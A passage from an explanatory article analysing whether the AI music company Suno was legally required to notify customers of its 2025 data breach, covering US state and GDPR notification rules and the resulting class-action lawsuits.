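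Suno ruled out only "individual" notices, so it may have told a regulator but not its customers, or it may have told nobody. It also didn't name the "applicable" laws. Suno is in Massachusetts and might have looked only at American rules, although its customers live in many countries.

### Massachusetts and California

The United States has no general federal law on breach notices. Public companies must tell investors about serious incidents, but Suno is privately owned, so its duties come mostly from state law. All 50 states have a breach notification law, according to guidance from the law firm Ropes & Gray quoted by Complete Music Update, and these laws generally require notice only when someone gains access to "certain categories" of personal information. Which state's law applies normally depends on where the customer lives.

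In Massachusetts, personal information means a resident's name (a first name or initial with a last name) together with at least one of these:

- a Social Security number
- a driver's licence or state identity card number
- a financial account number or a credit or debit card number that would give access to the person's account, with or without a security code

California's law also covers a name combined with a listed item, but its list is longer and includes medical and health insurance information, biometric data and genetic data. A card number counts only with any security code or password needed to use the account. The law also covers a username or email address, even without a name, when it is combined with a password or security answer that would open an online account.

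The table applies these definitions, and the European rules discussed below, to three sample customers.

| Data exposed | Notice to the customer in Massachusetts | Notice to the customer in California | Notice to a regulator in the EU or UK | Notice to the customer in the EU or UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address only | No | No | Probably | Probably not |
| Phone number used to sign up | No | No | Probably | Probably not |
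| Name, home address and last four card digits | Very probably not | Very probably not | Probably | Uncertain |

The easiest case is a customer whose only exposed data was an email address. Even if the address contains a full name, neither state lists an email address as the second item that must be exposed with the name. California also requires notice when an email address is exposed with a password or security answer, but Have I Been Pwned lists neither among the exposed data. If the hacker also took passwords, Suno had to notify its Californian customers.

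A phone number doesn't change the result. Some people signed up with one, so it could serve as a username, but an intruder would still need something else to open the account.

The customer with a Stripe record comes closer, because the hacker has their name and four digits of their card number. Neither list includes a home address. The four digits almost certainly don't count as a card number, because nobody can charge a card with them. Federal law lets shops print up to five digits on a receipt. It forbids printing the expiry date, which the Stripe records also contain, but Congress found in 2008 that properly shortening the number prevents card fraud even when the date is visible.

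Suno's position therefore holds up well in the two states where it is easiest to test. Other states have different lists, and North Dakota's includes dates of birth. Suno may have had a duty to notify users in another state, but a name, an address and four card digits would be an unusual trigger anywhere in the country.

### The EU and the UK

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK kept a very similar version after leaving the EU. Both laws apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in those places. The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. That covers nearly all the customer records, because a working email address or phone number can usually be traced to one person.

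The law then requires a company to notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The company must tell the affected people only if the risk to them is likely to be high. A company that doesn't have to tell its customers may therefore still have to tell the regulator.

The threshold for notifying the regulator applies to the breach as a whole, so the three sample customers don't need separate answers. An intruder deliberately copied tens of millions of contact details, some with home addresses and purchase histories. It is hard to call that unlikely to put anyone at risk, because the data has an obvious use in phishing. Under the European regulators' joint guidance, a company that sends a marketing email showing every recipient the others' addresses, a much milder breach, may have to notify the regulator if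 it affects a large number of people. No published figure shows how many of Suno's customers were in Europe, but millions of the 55 million addresses probably belonged to people there.

Suno said it identified the incident in November 2025. If it knew by the end of that month that the hacker had reached personal data, the 72-hour deadline passed by 3 December. A company that is still investigating can file a short notice first and add details later. Suno says it investigated immediately and had verified what was involved, which would weaken its best excuse, that it didn't yet know about the customer records.

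Whether Suno had to notify its customers is a closer question. People whose email address or phone number leaked may get more scam messages, but that risk is usually not high. The risk to the Stripe customers is harder to judge. Their records link a name, a home address and a purchase, which are more useful to a fraudster together than separately. But as far as anyone has reported, the hacker got no passwords or usable card numbers, so a regulator could reasonably decide either way.

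If Suno had no office in the EU, it would have had to notify the authority in each country where affected people lived, rather than a single lead regulator. The maximum fine for failing to notify is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with about $300 million in annual revenue, 2% is about $6 million, so the €10 million limit would apply. The equivalent UK limit is £8.7 million.

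### What regulators have done

No regulator is known to have opened an inquiry into the breach. In October 2026, Italy's competition authority opened an unrelated investigation into the terms Suno sets for its users, according to The News International's *Italy antitrust regulator opens investigation into AI music startup Suno* (2026). The terms under examination include broad licences over users' content, a waiver of moral rights, price changes at Suno's discretion and compulsory arbitration in the United States. The investigation shows that a European regulator regards Suno as serving consumers in its country, and serving consumers there is also what makes the GDPR apply.

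News reports don't mention Suno filing a notice with a regulator either. This is weak evidence that it filed none, because Suno probably had no duty to file in the American states considered here, where notices often become public, and European regulators generally don't publish the notices they receive. Mentioning a filing in July, when reporters were asking why it had told nobody, would have helped Suno's reputation. It may have stayed quiet because it hadn't filed, or because its lawyers didn't want to draw attention to a filing.

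European regulators can order a company to inform its customers if they decide that the risk is high. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its staff argued in 2022 that this ban can sometimes require a company to disclose a breach even when no notification law applies, for example if people could have protected themselves had they known. This is the strongest basis for arguing that Suno had to tell its users under American law, but it is much less certain than a duty under a state notification law would be.

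### The Rugnetta and Pilavian lawsuits

Two customers, Frank Rugnetta and Alec Pilavian, sued Suno in Massachusetts in July 2026. Each wants to represent other users in the US whose data the hacker took. Pilavian, who lives in Florida, filed in the federal court on 24 July. According to Complete Music Update, the lawsuits make four claims:

- negligence, meaning that Suno failed to take reasonable care of the data
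- breach of an implied contract, meaning an unwritten promise to protect the data that customers gave it
- breach of the implied duty to deal fairly under that contract
- unjust enrichment, meaning that Suno kept money it should have spent on security

Pilavian also wants a declaratory judgment, a formal ruling on the two sides' rights and duties, according to Interspace Music's *Suno Faces Class Action Over 55.3 Million User Data Breach*.

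None of these claims depends on a breach notification law. The lawyers may have concluded, as Suno did, that those laws don't cover the exposed data. They also had little reason to rely on the Massachusetts notification law, because the state's attorney general enforces it. California lets consumers claim fixed damages for some breaches without proving a loss, but that law also covers only listed kinds of data.

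Both complaints still emphasize Suno's silence. One alleges that users "were wholly unaware of the data breach for nine months", but fewer than eight months passed between the breach date given by Have I Been Pwned and 404 Media's article. Music Business Worldwide reports that Pilavian accuses Suno of using "cheap, ineffective security measures" and of leaving customers to guess who has their information.

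Pilavian asks for more than $5 million in damages. A class action must usually involve more than $5 million to qualify for federal court, so the figure is probably not an estimate of the customers' losses. Pilavian also asks the judge to order better security and at least ten years of credit monitoring for everyone in the class.

Credit monitoring is a poor fit for this breach. It warns people when someone tries to open a loan or card in their name, but it wouldn't stop a fake Suno bill from reaching their inbox. Opening a loan or card in the US usually takes a Social Security number, and nobody has reported any in the Suno data. Massachusetts requires companies to offer free monitoring after a breach only when Social Security numbers are involved, normally for 18 months.

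In its public response, Suno again described the exposed customer information as limited. It told reporters that it takes data security "extremely seriously" and was reviewing the complaint. News outlets have not reported a formal answer in court, a ruling or any other later step in either case. The lawsuits overlap so much that a judge would probably combine them.

Suno may try to keep Rugnetta and Pilavian out of court. American companies' terms commonly require arbitration, the practice that concerns the Italian authority, and often ban class actions too. If the two accepted similar terms, Suno could ask the judge to send each of them to a private arbitrator. That would be a serious setback for them, because one customer's loss from a leaked email address is too small to justify the cost of a case.

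### Negligence without a duty to notify

Suno can be right about the notification laws and still have been negligent, because those laws govern what a company does after it discovers a breach, while negligence is mainly about how it protected the data beforehand. If one employee's stolen credentials gave access to tens of millions of customer records, as the hacker's account implies, customers can argue that a careful company would have kept those systems apart, and prompt notice would not have ruled out that argument.

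A claim over the delay is separate and harder to win. To get damages, a customer would have to show a loss that an earlier warning would have prevented, such as money they sent to a scammer in March 2026 because they didn't know about the hack. Neither complaint, as reported, describes such a loss.

The customers' main difficulty is proving harm, which they must first do to establish standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* that a risk of future harm isn't enough on its own for people seeking damages. They need a concrete injury, although the risk may itself cause one.

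The federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts applied this rule to a data breach in 2023, in *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy*. One of the two plaintiffs had already suffered fraud when someone used her details to file a false tax return. The other knew of no misuse of her own data, but the court let her sue too because thieves had taken the data deliberately, someone had already misused part of the stolen data, and it included Social Security numbers. The court counted the time she had spent protecting herself as a present injury.

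Only part of that reasoning helps Suno's customers. The hacker took the data deliberately, but no misuse has come to light and the data is much less dangerous. The claim in one complaint that users have to spend "substantially more time, money and energy" protecting themselves is evidently meant to meet this kind of test. A judge may find it reasonable for a Stripe customer to spend time checking card statements. The argument is much weaker for people who lost only an email address, and they make up nearly the whole proposed class.

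Customers who establish standing must still prove a loss that negligence law compensates. Massachusetts generally doesn't allow negligence claims for financial losses without an injury or property damage. The same appeals court relied on that rule in 2009 to reject negligence claims by banks after thieves stole card data from the retailer TJX. The implied contract claim avoids this obstacle. Customers can argue that part of their subscription paid for security they never received, though only those who paid can make that argument.

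Similar claims sometimes survive the early stages in Massachusetts. Mealey's *Consolidated Suit Over Medical Device Firm's Data Breach Partly Dismissed* (2025) reports that a federal judge there largely allowed negligence, implied contract and unjust enrichment claims against a medical device manufacturer to proceed, but dismissed several claims under state consumer protection laws. The ruling is encouraging for Rugnetta and Pilavian, but a medical company is likely to hold more sensitive data than a music generator, and claims that survive a motion to dismiss can still fail later.

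### Whether Suno should have told them anyway

The best argument for Suno's silence is that a notice is useful only if people can act on it. Customers can do little about a leaked email address except be careful with messages, which they should do anyway. People who receive many such notices tend to stop reading them, including the ones about stolen passwords or Social Security numbers. Criminals can also copy a mass mailing about a breach to make convincing fakes. State legislators presumably considered some of this when they limited the notice requirement to listed kinds of data, and Suno followed that limit.

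Telling users about a breach doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. SoundCloud, a music streaming service, had a breach at about the same time and posted a statement on 15 December 2025. It said the intruders had taken no sensitive data, only already public information from about 20% of its accounts. Users sued anyway, according to ClassAction.org's *SoundCloud Data Breach Lawsuit Says Details of Nearly 30M Users Exposed*.

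SoundCloud's example still counts against Suno, because SoundCloud is in the same business and disclosed a breach that it considered minor. But SoundCloud had less choice than Suno, whose customers had noticed nothing. Some SoundCloud users were already getting error messages caused by security changes the company made after the breach, as TechRadar's *Soundcloud confirms data breach* explains, so it had to tell them something.

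The argument for telling customers is that only they could guard against the most likely harm, a convincing but fraudulent message about a real purchase. Suno could shut the hacker out, but it couldn't stop someone from sending such a message. Customers who knew that a stranger had their purchase details would have had good reason to distrust it. Suno could also have warned them easily, since it had their email addresses.

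Suno also had an interest in whether its users needed to be told. It settled with Warner in November 2025 and raised over $400 million before the public learned of the breach. Nothing published suggests that either deal influenced its decision. But a company in that position is a poor judge of whether its customers need to hear bad news, and Suno's customers had no way to check its judgement. Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock told CPO Magazine that regulators and customers will care less about the 55.3 million figure than about "what Suno knew, when it knew it and how it responded".

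The argument for silence is reasonable for the millions of people who had only their email address taken, but weak for the tens of thousands whose Stripe records included their name and home address. If Suno knew in November that the hacker had those records, it should have written to those customers. Sending them a short message and posting a notice on its website for everyone else would have avoided most of the problems of a mass mailing.
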